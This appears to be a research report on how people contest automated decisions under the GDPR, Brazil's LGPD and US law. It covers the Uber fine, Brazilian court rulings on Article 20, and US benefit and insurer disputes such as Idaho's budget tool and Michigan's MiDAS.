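According to the CNIL, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. It considered their effect on drivers significant because a blocked driver cannot take rides or earn money. It also found that Uber breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

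In the Amsterdam drivers' lawsuits, employees had checked the cases, but the appeal judges thought the checks were symbolic. In the regulator's case there were no checks, so the decision gives other companies little guidance on how much an employee must do before a decision stops being solely automated. A company whose staff spend ten seconds on each flag can still argue that its position differs from Uber's.

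Uber disputes both the facts and the amount of the fine. It told Sterling of Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that a human reviewed every fraud case before it permanently closed an account. It said temporary blocks were usually brief. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company described the policies as "discontinued years ago".

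The argument about temporary blocks may be the most important one on appeal for other platforms. If a block of a day or two does not affect a driver seriously enough, Article 22 does not apply to it, even if no human was involved. In the 2021 lawsuit, the Amsterdam District Court accepted that Uber's initial block was automated but thought it too short to have a serious enough effect. The regulator has now taken the opposite view. It has the better argument for drivers who depend on each week's earnings and cannot know when a block will end, but the answer may depend on how long the blocks lasted.

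Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That would be about €6.5 million per driver. But the count covers only one of the five years and excludes temporary blocks for suspected fraud, which were probably far more common. The authority has not published the total number of drivers affected.

The authority based the fine on Uber's size, not on a number of victims. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion, and the authority imposed a little under half of that. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion imposed on Meta in 2023.

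Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the Board published its summary in October. In August 2026 the company was still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. If the new appeal takes as long as those disputes, drivers the software blocked in 2018 will have waited more than ten years to learn whether Uber broke the law.

The French drivers will not receive any of the fine, which goes to the Dutch state. PersonalData.IO is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation. The fine may protect future drivers, since other platforms now know what blocking a driver without review could cost them. But it does not give anyone a second decision on a past deactivation, and the French drivers have not yet received one.

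### The missing numbers

The most important missing figure is the number of people who ask a controller for human intervention or contest a solely automated decision under Article 22(3). The GDPR requires controllers to answer these requests but not to publish how many they receive, how many decisions the requests concern or how many of those decisions they reverse. Without these numbers, nobody can calculate a rate of use or reversal for Article 22 in any EU country.

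Regulators' own files could partly show how often people use these rights. Article 59 of the GDPR requires each authority to publish an annual report, which may list the types of infringement people complain about but does not have to. If an authority counted complaints about automated decisions separately, the figures would show how many people complained, but not how many gave up before complaining.

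The European Data Protection Board, itself a controller, reports that it received 12 requests in 2025 from people using their rights over data it holds. These rights come from Articles 17 to 24 of a separate regulation for EU institutions, which includes a counterpart to Article 22. A bank could publish the same figure just as easily. To be useful, it would have to count requests under each right separately, which the Board did not do, because a single total doesn't show whether people wanted a copy of their data or a new decision.

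The EU's Digital Services Act already requires larger online platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about content removals and account suspensions, how long they take to handle them, and how often they reverse their decisions. Researchers can therefore estimate how often people challenge a suspended social media account and how often they succeed, but they cannot do the same for refused loans, which usually matter more to the people affected.

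The Uber case has the same gap. About 170 drivers complained through the Ligue, but nobody has published how many French drivers Uber blocked, so the complainants could be a large or tiny share of those affected.

Nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they could ask for a human to intervene when an automated system makes a decision about them, according to PPC Land's report on research that the Dutch authority published in April 2026. These people would be unlikely to ask for a review even if a good reviewer were available. The survey doesn't show whether the others would recognise an automated refusal or know where to write.

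### Recruitment in 2027

The European Data Protection Board announced on 11 November 2026, in *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*, that it had chosen the topic for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, in which European regulators plan to examine the same issue together. The topic is automated decision-making in recruitment, including AI tools, according to *Automated Recruitment*, a blog post by the software vendor Privacy Track. The title of the CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD* confirms that the action concerns recruitment with AI.

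This will be the sixth such action. Earlier ones covered subjects such as access requests and the right to erasure. National authorities decide whether to join. Some may only send questionnaires, while others open formal investigations that can end in fines. The European Data Protection Board then combines and analyses the national results and can follow them up at national or European level, according to its *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*.

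Recruitment is a sensible choice because complaints are unlikely to reveal much about it. A job applicant whom software ranked 1,400th receives the same rejection as one whom a recruiter considered carefully. None of the six fines in the table concerned job applicants.

The action could also produce some of the missing numbers if every participating authority asked employers how many applications their software screened out in a year, how many of those applicants requested human review, and how many then got an interview. Europe would then have its first figures, for one kind of decision, on how often people ask for review and how often the decision is reversed. Because employers would be reporting on themselves, as controllers did in 2024, authorities would need to check a sample of the answers against employers' records. They could also send in test applications, just as researchers have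 sent test access requests.

Employers do not have to tell applicants about high-risk AI systems under the AI Act until 2 December 2027, so most people whose applications regulators examine in 2027 will have applied before that duty began. The GDPR already requires employers to disclose solely automated decisions, but an employer who believes that its recruiters make the decisions will not have given that notice. A low number of requests for review in 2027 would therefore prove little.

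## How often Brazilians use the right of review

As in Europe, nobody can calculate how often Brazilians use the right of review, because controllers do not have to publish how many requests they receive. But researchers in Brazil count the court rulings that cite each right the LGPD gives people over their data, which nobody does for Europe as a whole. Silva, Costa and colleagues (2026) found in *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* that judges cited review of automated decisions more often than any other of these rights.

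### How the researchers counted

The survey is a joint project of Cedis, a research centre on law and the internet at the Brazilian institute IDP, and the legal search company Jusbrasil. Jusbrasil searched official gazettes and court websites for documents published between 2 October 2024 and 1 October 2025 that contained the LGPD's name or number, or the Portuguese for "protection of personal data". It found 24,634 documents, up from 15,921 a year earlier.

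Many of these documents mention the law only in passing, so an AI tool graded each one from 1 to 4 by how much data protection mattered in it. The researchers kept those graded 3 or 4 that also named a specific article of the LGPD and were judgments by a trial judge or an appeal panel.

| Documents | Number |
|---|---|
| Matched the search | 24,634 |
| Discussed data protection in substance (levels 3 and 4) | 8,709 |
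| Were also judgments naming an article of the LGPD | 5,555 |
| Named a specific right of the person affected | 613 |
| Named review of automated decisions | 230 |
| Named review and concerned credit scores | 94 |

Volunteers checked a random sample of 300 documents and found that the tool had identified the articles and graded relevance correctly about 94% of the time. This check supports the large totals better than the small ones. Review rulings make up only 4% of the 5,555, so a sample of 300 would contain about a dozen at most. If the tool had wrongly assigned the right to 2% of the other rulings, more than 100 of the 230 cases would have been false, and the tool's overall accuracy would still have been high.

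Even so, the ranking is probably right, because judges usually cite Article 20 by number, which is easy for software to find, and review led the next right by 86 rulings. Correction of data came second with 144 rulings, followed by anonymisation, blocking or erasure with 127, access with 121 and general information about processing with 109. Some rulings named more than one right.

The Future of Privacy Forum's review of European practice up to 2022 included only 19 court rulings, from many countries and several years. The Brazilian researchers found 230 in Brazil in one year, partly because they searched systematically, whereas the European review picked out documents of interest. Even allowing for that, 230 is a lot by European standards.

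### Drivers, account holders and borrowers

State courts heard 65% of the review cases and labour courts 34%, mostly at first instance. The disputes were of three kinds:

- Drivers and couriers sued platforms that had blocked them for breaking the terms of use. They wanted their accounts back and compensation for lost earnings.
- Users of social networks and online marketplaces sued over accounts that a moderation system had suspended without notice or a chance to reply. They usually asked for damages.
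- Consumers disputed how a credit agency had calculated their score, or why a lender had refused them without a clear explanation.

In the labour courts, 80% of the defendants were companies that match workers with customers. Drivers in these courts usually ask the judge to recognise an employment relationship and order the platform to pay what it would owe a dismissed employee. Judges use Article 20 to decide whether the platform ended the relationship lawfully, and sometimes how much compensation it owes, but the article does not settle whether the driver was an employee. The regional labour court in Ceará that ruled for a driver in August 2025 also found that he was an employee.

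Of the 230 rulings, 94 were about credit scores, and labour courts issued about 78. If no credit case went to a labour court, which is likely, the state courts decided fewer than 60 cases about blocked drivers and suspended accounts.

### Citing the right and using it

A judge can cite Article 20 in a case where nobody wanted a review. Most of the 94 credit-score cases began with a complaint about a debt listed on a negotiation platform, or about a company selling personal data. Judges often mentioned review among consumers' safeguards, then decided on other grounds. The article may have counted against some consumers, because a judge can be readier to accept a scoring practice if the people scored could have asked for a review.

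Excluding the credit cases leaves about 136 rulings in which Article 20 was more likely to affect the outcome. Silva and colleagues do not report how many claimants won, so their count does not give a reversal rate.

The count also misses disputes over automated decisions that judges decided without applying the LGPD. Velloso and Souza searched for rulings on the removal of ride-hailing drivers between January 2022 and January 2024 and found about 300 in São Paulo's state court alone, excluding criminal matters. Many judges treated these cases as ordinary contract disputes. A driver whose lawyer argued only breach of contract may have wanted the same review as one who cited Article 20, but would not appear among the 230.

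Both figures are small next to the number of people who could be affected. Brazil's statistics office counted 1.5 million people working through apps in 2022. Even if all 230 rulings had concerned app workers, that would be about one ruling for every 6,500 workers. Nobody has published how many of these workers the platforms blocked.

### The ruling on a deactivated driver

The most important judgment on Article 20 came shortly before the survey period. In June 2024, a panel of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça decided REsp 2.135.783, brought by a man whose driver profile the ride-hailing company 99 had removed. He said he had never driven for 99 and that someone had used his data to open a false profile. The lower courts did not accept this, and the Superior Tribunal de Justiça does not re-examine facts.

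The trial judge and the appeal court in Brasília ruled for 99, finding that it had only used a right under its terms and owed the driver no hearing beforehand.

The higher court agreed that a driver and a platform have a commercial contract, not an employment or consumer relationship. But it held that the constitutional right to answer an accusation also applies between private parties. The judges cited a survey in which 97.3% of ride-hailing drivers described themselves as highly dependent on the platforms. They also reasoned that the information a platform uses to remove a driver, including passengers' complaints, is personal data, so the LGPD applies. They concluded that Article 20 lets the driver request a review because the removal decision defines the driver's professional profile.

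After this ruling, a platform that removes a driver should:

1. tell the driver why;
2. explain the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision if the driver asks; and
3. give the driver a chance to respond and have the decision reviewed.

The platform can suspend a driver before hearing the defence for serious accusations such as sexual harassment, racism, theft or assault. The driver can still go to court after the platform's final decision.

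The man still lost. 99 had told him its reasons when he contacted the company, and the judges found that he had been able to defend himself "as far as possible". They accepted a simple exchange between the driver and the company, whereas the Amsterdam appeal judges had looked closely at what Uber's employees did. A platform could therefore comply by sending a reason, reading the reply and confirming its decision, even if this corrected few mistakes.

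Before the ruling, state courts were divided. Velloso and Souza found that courts in nine states mostly required notice and a chance to respond, while courts in 15 mostly let platforms rely on their terms. They found no relevant rulings in two other states, and Rio de Janeiro's court had taken a test case on the question. The 2024 judgment did not end the disagreement, because it guides lower courts but does not formally bind them in other cases.

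Platforms also have an advantage in evidence. In a ruling reported in July 2026, the TJMG, the state court of Minas Gerais, accepted Uber's system records and screenshots as proof of what a driver had done, reasoning that their whole relationship took place in the app. Courts can hardly avoid relying on a platform's records when no others exist, but a driver who believes those records are wrong then has very little independent evidence to challenge them.

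### Must a driver ask the platform first?

Judges still disagree on whether a person who sues must prove that they first asked the platform for a review. The wording of Article 20 supports requiring this proof, because it gives a person the right "to request" a review, and a company that received no request has not refused one. Many judges similarly expect a consumer to write to the credit database to ask for a correction before suing over an outdated entry. A request is also cheaper than a lawsuit and could solve the problem in days.

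People who lose an account may also lose the in-app channel for complaints, and some organisations have no working contact point. In June 2026 the ANPD was considering penalties against 21 public bodies and companies that had not responded to its orders to name a data protection officer and open a channel for requests, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026). The delivery platform iFood was among those with unresolved issues.

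Courts can reasonably expect a driver to have requested a review if the platform told the driver about the decision, gave the reason and explained where to ask. Requiring a request without this information protects the companies that communicate worst. Proof should also be less of an obstacle than some judges make it. The platform keeps the messages, and Article 42 of the LGPD lets a judge shift the burden of proof to the controller when the evidence would be excessively hard for the data subject to produce.

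### Why people go to court

Brazil's small-claims courts, the *Juizados Especiais*, make it cheap to sue. Under a 1995 law, they hear civil claims worth up to 40 monthly minimum wages, and a person claiming up to 20 does not need a lawyer. Claimants pay no court fees at first instance and normally do not pay the other side's lawyer if they lose. For a small claim, this removes much of the cost that, in Galanter's account, would make a one-shotter (someone who rarely goes to court) give up. Appeals require a lawyer and usually fees.

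Silva and colleagues do not count small-claims rulings separately, but two of their five example rulings under Article 20 came from small-claims appeal panels, in Alagoas and Rio Grande do Norte. Small-claims courts take only simpler cases, so a judge may dismiss a claim that would need an expert to examine a scoring model. Claimants there do better to argue that the company gave no reasons, because a judge can check that from the correspondence.

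Consumer law helps borrowers and social network users because it lets judges shift the burden of proof to the company. Some São Paulo judges expect a social network to prove that a user broke its rules. Drivers cannot rely on this law, because the Superior Tribunal de Justiça does not regard them as the platforms' consumers. That may explain why Article 20 matters more in their cases. A driver without employment or consumer protection has to rely on the contract, the constitution and the LGPD, while a consumer with a faulty credit score has other ways to win.

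People can also claim damages for moral harm, meaning humiliation, distress or other non-financial injury. In one case, a woman booked a rental car online and received a confirmation, but the company refused to hand over the car because of an "internal data analysis". When she asked why, it said the LGPD prevented it from telling her. She sued in 2023, and in September 2025 a judge in Minas Gerais ruled that the company had used a law meant to protect her to shield itself, and awarded her damages. The money compensated her for the refusal, but by then a second decision on the rental would have been useless.

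An unrelated case gives an idea of the sums claimants can win. Paraíba's state court (TJPB) awarded R$15,000 against a ride-hailing company after a driver refused a religious leader a ride in a discriminatory message. She had sued in a small-claims court under consumer law. That amount is worth pursuing for someone who pays no fees, and it is well below the limit for suing without a lawyer.

Judges disagree about when they may presume moral harm. In August 2025, one panel of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça presumed it when a company had wrongly made ordinary personal data available to others. In November, another panel required proof of actual harm. Neither case concerned review, but requiring proof would make some Article 20 claims less attractive. A blocked driver can usually prove lost earnings, but someone refused a rental car may have little to show beyond embarrassment.

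A complaint to the ANPD offers none of this money, because the regulator cannot award compensation to the person who complained.

### The ANPD's slow work on Article 20

The ANPD has been working on Article 20 for years but has not yet issued rules on it. *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026) describes its progress up to 30 June 2026. In May 2024, work began on an artificial intelligence project meant mainly to explain how Article 20 applies. The ANPD invited comments that November, and two years after the project began, its staff were still drafting the text. A separate regulation on people's rights was further along, but the board had yet to decide whether to hold a public consultation.

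From 1 September to 16 October 2026, the ANPD (2026) accepted comments on its draft plan for the next two years, the *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028*. Under the draft, the board would approve the regulation on people's rights in the first half of 2027. That regulation should set deadlines and procedures for answering requests, including those under Article 20.

The draft would leave the harder questions for later, in a separate item on automated decisions. They are what a fair review procedure involves, when a human must take part and how much a controller has to explain. Since the 2019 veto, the law has left open when a human must take part. The ANPD plans an impact analysis in the first half of 2028 and a consultation in the second half, but has set no date for a final rule. Its reasons for taking up the subject include the court rulings on ride-hailing apps, so it will probably start from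 what the judges decided.

In other parts of the draft, the ANPD plans to approve rules in the second half of 2028 on using personal data to assess credit risk and on how users can contest decisions about online content. These rules would affect the same disputes.

The ANPD also does not appear to have penalised anyone for refusing a review. It does punish other breaches, such as TikTok's failure to protect the data of children and adolescents, for which it fined the company R$153.7 million in August (ANPD, 2026). But it finishes few cases. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, reports that 28 sanction proceedings, or 78% of the total, were still open when the ANPD's first president left in November 2026. This implies that the ANPD had opened about 36 and concluded eight in six years.

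The ANPD may become more active, since it made people's rights and artificial intelligence two of its four enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027 (ANPD, 2025). Until that leads to decisions, a blocked driver has a much better chance of getting a ruling from a judge than from the regulator. But each judgment settles one driver's case, while a regulation could require every platform to give reasons and offer a review, including to people who would never sue.

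### The AI bill

Congress could also strengthen the right itself. In December 2024 the Senate approved PL 2338/2023, a general AI bill, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text would let people affected by high-risk AI systems demand an explanation, contest a decision and obtain human review, with allowances for the context, the risk and the state of the technology. For those systems only, it would restore part of what the LGPD lost in 2019.

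Companies have also cited the bill in asking the ANPD to wait. *Agenda Prioritária do Fórum* (2025), a business forum's position paper, urged the ANPD to be cautious about regulating AI because of the Senate vote, and to limit itself to LGPD articles that cannot work without further rules. That limit is a weak reason to delay rules on Article 20, since judges already disagree about what the article requires.

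Lobato (2026) reported in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* that bills on artificial intelligence were still before Congress in September 2026. PL 2338/2023 does not appear to have become law by December 2026, so Brazilians who want a review still depend on Article 20 as Congress left it in 2019.

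## How often automated decisions are challenged in the United States

American health insurers have to report how much care they refuse, and some must also report how many refusals people appeal and how many the insurers then reverse. Europe and Brazil lack such figures for automated decisions, and researchers in Brazil can count court rulings but not requests for review. But the American figures cover every refusal, whether a doctor, a clerk or a program made it, and nobody knows how many of the refusals software shaped. The few lawsuits against particular programs show what the software did.

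### Appeals against health insurers

Medicare is the federal health insurance for older people and some disabled people. Many of them choose Medicare Advantage, which private insurers provide. These insurers nearly always require prior authorisation for some care, meaning they must approve it before they will pay. In 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

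About 470,000 refusals led to an appeal, about 380,000 appeals succeeded, and 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. The four-fifths success rate can't be applied to the unchallenged refusals, because doctors probably appeal their strongest cases, and some appeals succeed only because the doctor adds a document missing from the first request. But if even a quarter of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, that would be about 900,000 errors, more than twice as many as appeals corrected.

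The rates also differ widely between insurers. Patients appealed 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% at CVS. Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals that people appealed. It could probably have found most of those errors itself by asking for the missing documents or looking more carefully the first time.

| Refusals | Year | Share of requests or claims refused | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded, at least partly |
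|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation | 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation | 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Marketplace plans, claims after treatment | 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers | 2025 | 12% | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers | 2025 | 14% | Not published | 47% |
| Marketplace plans, prior authorisation, largest insurers | 2025 | 18% | Not published | 43% |

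The marketplace row for 2024 covers plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million refused claims from in-network doctors and hospitals, and at least 262,982 appeals. Appeals reversed roughly one refusal in 900.

The very low appeal rate partly reflects the kinds of claims insurers denied. These claims were submitted after treatment, and a quarter of insurers' reasons for denial were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, while only 5% were that the care was not medically necessary. A patient whose hospital sends the same bill twice has nothing to appeal. Other people do not know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

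Patients with Marketplace plans who lose their appeal to the insurer must request an outside review themselves, and they do so in about 4% of cases. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its refusal must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that this requirement makes insurers more careful at the first appeal, which may help explain why they reverse so many refusals.

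A new federal rule required insurers in several programmes to post their 2025 rates by March 2026, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from the largest insurers. The fall from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may not be real, because the newer figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests. Insurers do not have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate from the new data how often people appeal. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of appeals may have rejected them all or received none.

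In the same data, insurers typically answered a request in about a day. KFF thinks this partly reflects their growing use of AI and electronic systems, but speed alone does not show whether software recommended a refusal. Regulators could find out by requiring insurers to report separately the refusals that software recommended.

### Social Security disability claims

People appeal far more often when the Social Security Administration refuses them disability benefits. Officials refuse most first applications. A large minority of refused applicants ask for a second look, and officials then reverse roughly one refusal in seven. Applicants who go on to a hearing before an administrative law judge win about half the time. A successful claim can bring monthly payments for years, which makes an appeal more worthwhile than one over a single medical bill.

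Like the insurers' figures, these rates cover every refusal. The agency uses a predictive model mainly to find strong applications that staff can approve quickly. An applicant with a low score may wait longer, but the score may not be the reason for a refusal.

### Idaho's budget tool

Lawyers have been suing over benefit formulas since long before the recent interest in AI. In 2020, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, reviewed cases about disability benefits. The Idaho case has lasted longest and left the most detailed public record of how a state built its formula.

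Idaho pays for care at home for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for a place in an institution. Each year, software sets a limit on what the state will spend on each of them. An assessor fills in a six-page form about needs such as feeding, mobility and nursing, then enters the answers into the software, which starts with a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one woman in 2011–12, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

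In July 2011, Idaho told participants in a Medicaid program that it was cutting their budgets, and some of them sued. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (D. Idaho 2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill describes how staff had calculated the new amounts. They started with the records of 3,512 participants and threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody or incomplete payment totals, and one participant's budget was listed as $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number.

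The state argued that 733 records were still a large enough sample. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested that there were undiscovered ones too. One region was clearly underrepresented, for example. Staff had estimated that the tool would give up to 15% of participants too little, but the state had never checked how many people received too little. It also knew that it should recalculate the tool every year but had not.

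Participants could once ask staff to reconsider their budgets, and 62% of the budgets reconsidered went up. The state then abolished this step. In the remaining appeal, a manager read the file and could raise a budget only for the participant's "health and safety", which no rule defined. Managers who refused gave no reason. The participant could go on to a hearing, but the hearing officer had no power to change a budget.

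People also could not prove that an assessor had made a mistake. The scores came from a copyrighted booklet that the state did not let participants use at hearings. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state paid nobody specifically to help with appeals. One service coordinator testified that none of her clients could manage an appeal alone.

In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, in breach of due process. He ordered the state to produce a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly, to define "health and safety", to give reasons for refusals and to let participants use the relevant parts of the booklet. Before confirming a cut, the state also had to find a competent person who would commit to helping the participant. Few rulings on automated decisions go this far, because people with a right to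 appeal normally have to find such help themselves.

The participants got temporary relief much sooner than a new system. An early injunction restored the budgets of those who had sued, and in 2014 Winmill extended it to everyone in the programme. The extension was worth more than $16 million, according to *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, a statement from the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the participants. The two sides then settled, and the state agreed to replace the tool. They hoped to finish by 2019, and Winmill later set a deadline of June 2022.

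The state missed that deadline as well. It had chosen a new assessment whose publisher refused to let participants see the user's manual. Winmill ruled in 2023 that keeping the manual secret would be unconstitutional, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (D. Idaho 2025), he held the state in contempt, mainly because it had postponed the new tool instead of asking him for more time. But he found that it had made serious efforts, and he did not blame it for failing to foresee the dispute over the manual. After 13 years on the case, he wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

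In January 2026 Idaho was "back to square one" in its search for a replacement, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). Meanwhile, each participant's budget stays at the highest level it has reached since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The lawsuit has therefore protected participants from cuts for more than a decade, but it has not given them a program that works.

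Even that protection may have a downside. In 2026, Idaho lawmakers proposed cutting $21.8 million from the rates the state pays care providers. According to News From The States, some of them said that earlier increases had been meant partly for the new budget tool, which never arrived.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

In Arkansas, an algorithm replaced nurses' judgment in ARChoices, a Medicaid program with about 8,800 participants. Seven participants said it had cut their hours of care by 43% on average, according to Justia's case summary, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The lawsuit over the algorithm was about the lack of proper public notice, not whether the algorithm worked.

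One of the seven, Bradley Ledgerwood, had also appealed individually, and a hearing officer overturned the cut to his hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. His appeal did not help anyone else in the scheme, and the program remained in place for his next assessment.

The lawsuit also helped only a few people at first. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says on its website that the February 2017 order stopped it from reducing the hours of those who had sued. Other participants had to wait until 14 May 2018, when Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the program for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

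The department then issued an emergency rule to keep the program going. Griffen held the department in contempt nine days after his order, but the state's supreme court overturned that finding five to two. In dissent, Chief Justice John Dan Kemp accused the department of "running to the legislature", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

The department had some reason not to go back to the old system after a judge barred the new method. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that an official from the federal government, which pays most of the cost of Medicaid, had told the department that nurses could not use their discretion to allocate hours.

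The department eventually adopted a new rule, and Griffen lifted his order. The supreme court then dismissed the state's appeal because there was nothing left to decide, Womack wrote for the court in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The participants had won a delay and a chance to comment on the next rule.

### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a program that generated fraud accusations. It compared what people reported when they claimed benefits with what employers reported paying them. One of its methods was to spread a worker's pay evenly over three months, so someone who worked for the first six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits could seem to have been working and claiming at the same time.

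When the program found a mismatch, it sent the person multiple-choice questions, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If the person did not answer within ten days, the program recorded a finding of fraud. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds. Many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the appeal deadline had passed.

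In 2015 the state stopped making these findings without human involvement, and it later reviewed its old cases. It found that 85% of the roughly 40,000 fraud findings made by software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the roughly 22,600 made with some human involvement. Unlike the insurers' reversal rates, these figures include people who never appealed, so they are much closer to a true error rate. The employees seem to have caught many of the program's mistakes but missed many others.

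People who had lost money sued Michigan in September 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state argued that they had sued too late because the time limit ran from the notices accusing them of fraud. In 2019 Michigan's highest court ruled that the limit ran from the day the state took their money. In 2022 the same court held, by four votes to three, that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. The state agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

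In a parallel federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, the plaintiffs sued the agency's officials and the companies that had helped build the system. In 2019 the federal appeals court held that the officials could not rely on qualified immunity at that stage. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they broke a clearly established rule, and the judges considered the right to notice and a hearing clearly established. But the plaintiffs lost in 2023, and the federal courts awarded them nothing.

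Most of the wrongly accused got their money back through Michigan's own review, without having to join a lawsuit. The state had promised such reviews in 2017, at the end of a separate federal case that the United Auto Workers union helped bring. The review was the most effective remedy in the three states, and it was possible because Michigan had kept the old cases and agreed to look at all of them.

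### Missing the appeal

In April 2024, the state of Nebraska notified Gillian Filyaw that she was losing Medicaid because her "income exceeds standards". The notice did not show what income the state had counted. She had 90 days to request a hearing and could keep her coverage in the meantime if she asked within about ten days. She did not appeal, and her coverage ended on 1 May. In June she sued over the notice, alleging that the state had sent the same one to 22,000 other people.

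A state is generally immune from lawsuits in federal court unless it consents. Under an exception from *Ex parte Young* (1908), a person can sue state officials to stop a continuing breach of federal law. Filyaw therefore had to show that the breach was continuing and that she wanted a remedy for the future.

Filyaw lost in a federal appeals court by two votes to one in August 2025. Smith (2025), writing for the majority in *Filyaw v. Corsi*, said that any breach had ended when the state sent the notice, and that her loss of Medicaid cover was only an effect of that breach. She had been offered a hearing and had not taken it. The majority also thought she was unlikely to receive such a notice again, because she would first have to qualify for Medicaid, enrol and then earn too much to stay eligible. It did not decide whether the notice was adequate.

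Chief Judge Steven Colloton dissented. Filyaw complained that the notice was too vague for her to use a hearing properly, so in his view the majority could not count the hearing against her without first assuming that the notice was adequate. Other courts have let people sue when they received no notice at all. Under the majority's approach, a state that sends an uninformative letter is therefore safer from a federal lawsuit than a state that sends no letter, even though both may leave people unable to defend themselves.

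The majority had a reasonable point about this plaintiff, who never claimed that she was still eligible. But its reasoning would apply equally to someone whose income a program had miscalculated. Neither opinion mentions software. A person who receives only three words of explanation cannot know whether software was involved or whether an appeal is worth the trouble.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 January 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Filyaw v. Corsi*. The ruling therefore stands in the seven states this appeals court covers, including Arkansas. People there can still sue in federal court if they appeal first. Smith (2022) allowed a due process case by Arkansas Medicaid recipients to continue. They had appealed when the state ended their benefits, got them back, and wanted to stop the state from sending inadequate notices again. Filyaw's lawyers also hoped to represent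 everyone who received the same letter, but they did not argue this in their opening brief on appeal, so the judges considered only her own risk.

### Suing over insurers' prediction tools

Patients in Medicare Advantage face a different obstacle, called exhaustion. They must normally complete every level of the appeals process before they can sue. Someone who needs three weeks in a nursing home after an operation may go home or die before the process ends.

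*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a case in Minnesota, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families of patients who have since died allege that UnitedHealth relied on the tool's estimates to cut off care that doctors had recommended. The company denies that the tool makes decisions about cover. In February 2025 a federal judge excused the families from finishing the appeals process and let them continue with claims that the insurer had broken its contract and acted in bad faith. He dismissed their other claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. The ruling did not settle what part the tool had played in any refusal.

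Post-acute care is a likely place to find more disputes. Insurers refuse requests for it much more often than other requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. But patients who sue over a prediction tool must usually show that it contributed to their own denial, and the insurer's letter may not mention the tool.

### Federal rules for high-impact AI

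The federal government requires its own agencies to offer some of what these plaintiffs lacked. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to comply. They must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who work with them and make sure that humans can intervene. Where appropriate, affected people must be able to get a timely human review and appeal. An agency must stop using a system that falls short unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

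These rules would have done little in Idaho, Arkansas or Michigan, because states run Medicaid and unemployment insurance. The memorandum's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, which would probably exclude much of MiDAS. An agency can also argue that an official's judgment was the principal basis for a decision, much as European companies argue that a decision was not solely automated. A person who gets no human review normally cannot sue an agency for ignoring the memorandum.

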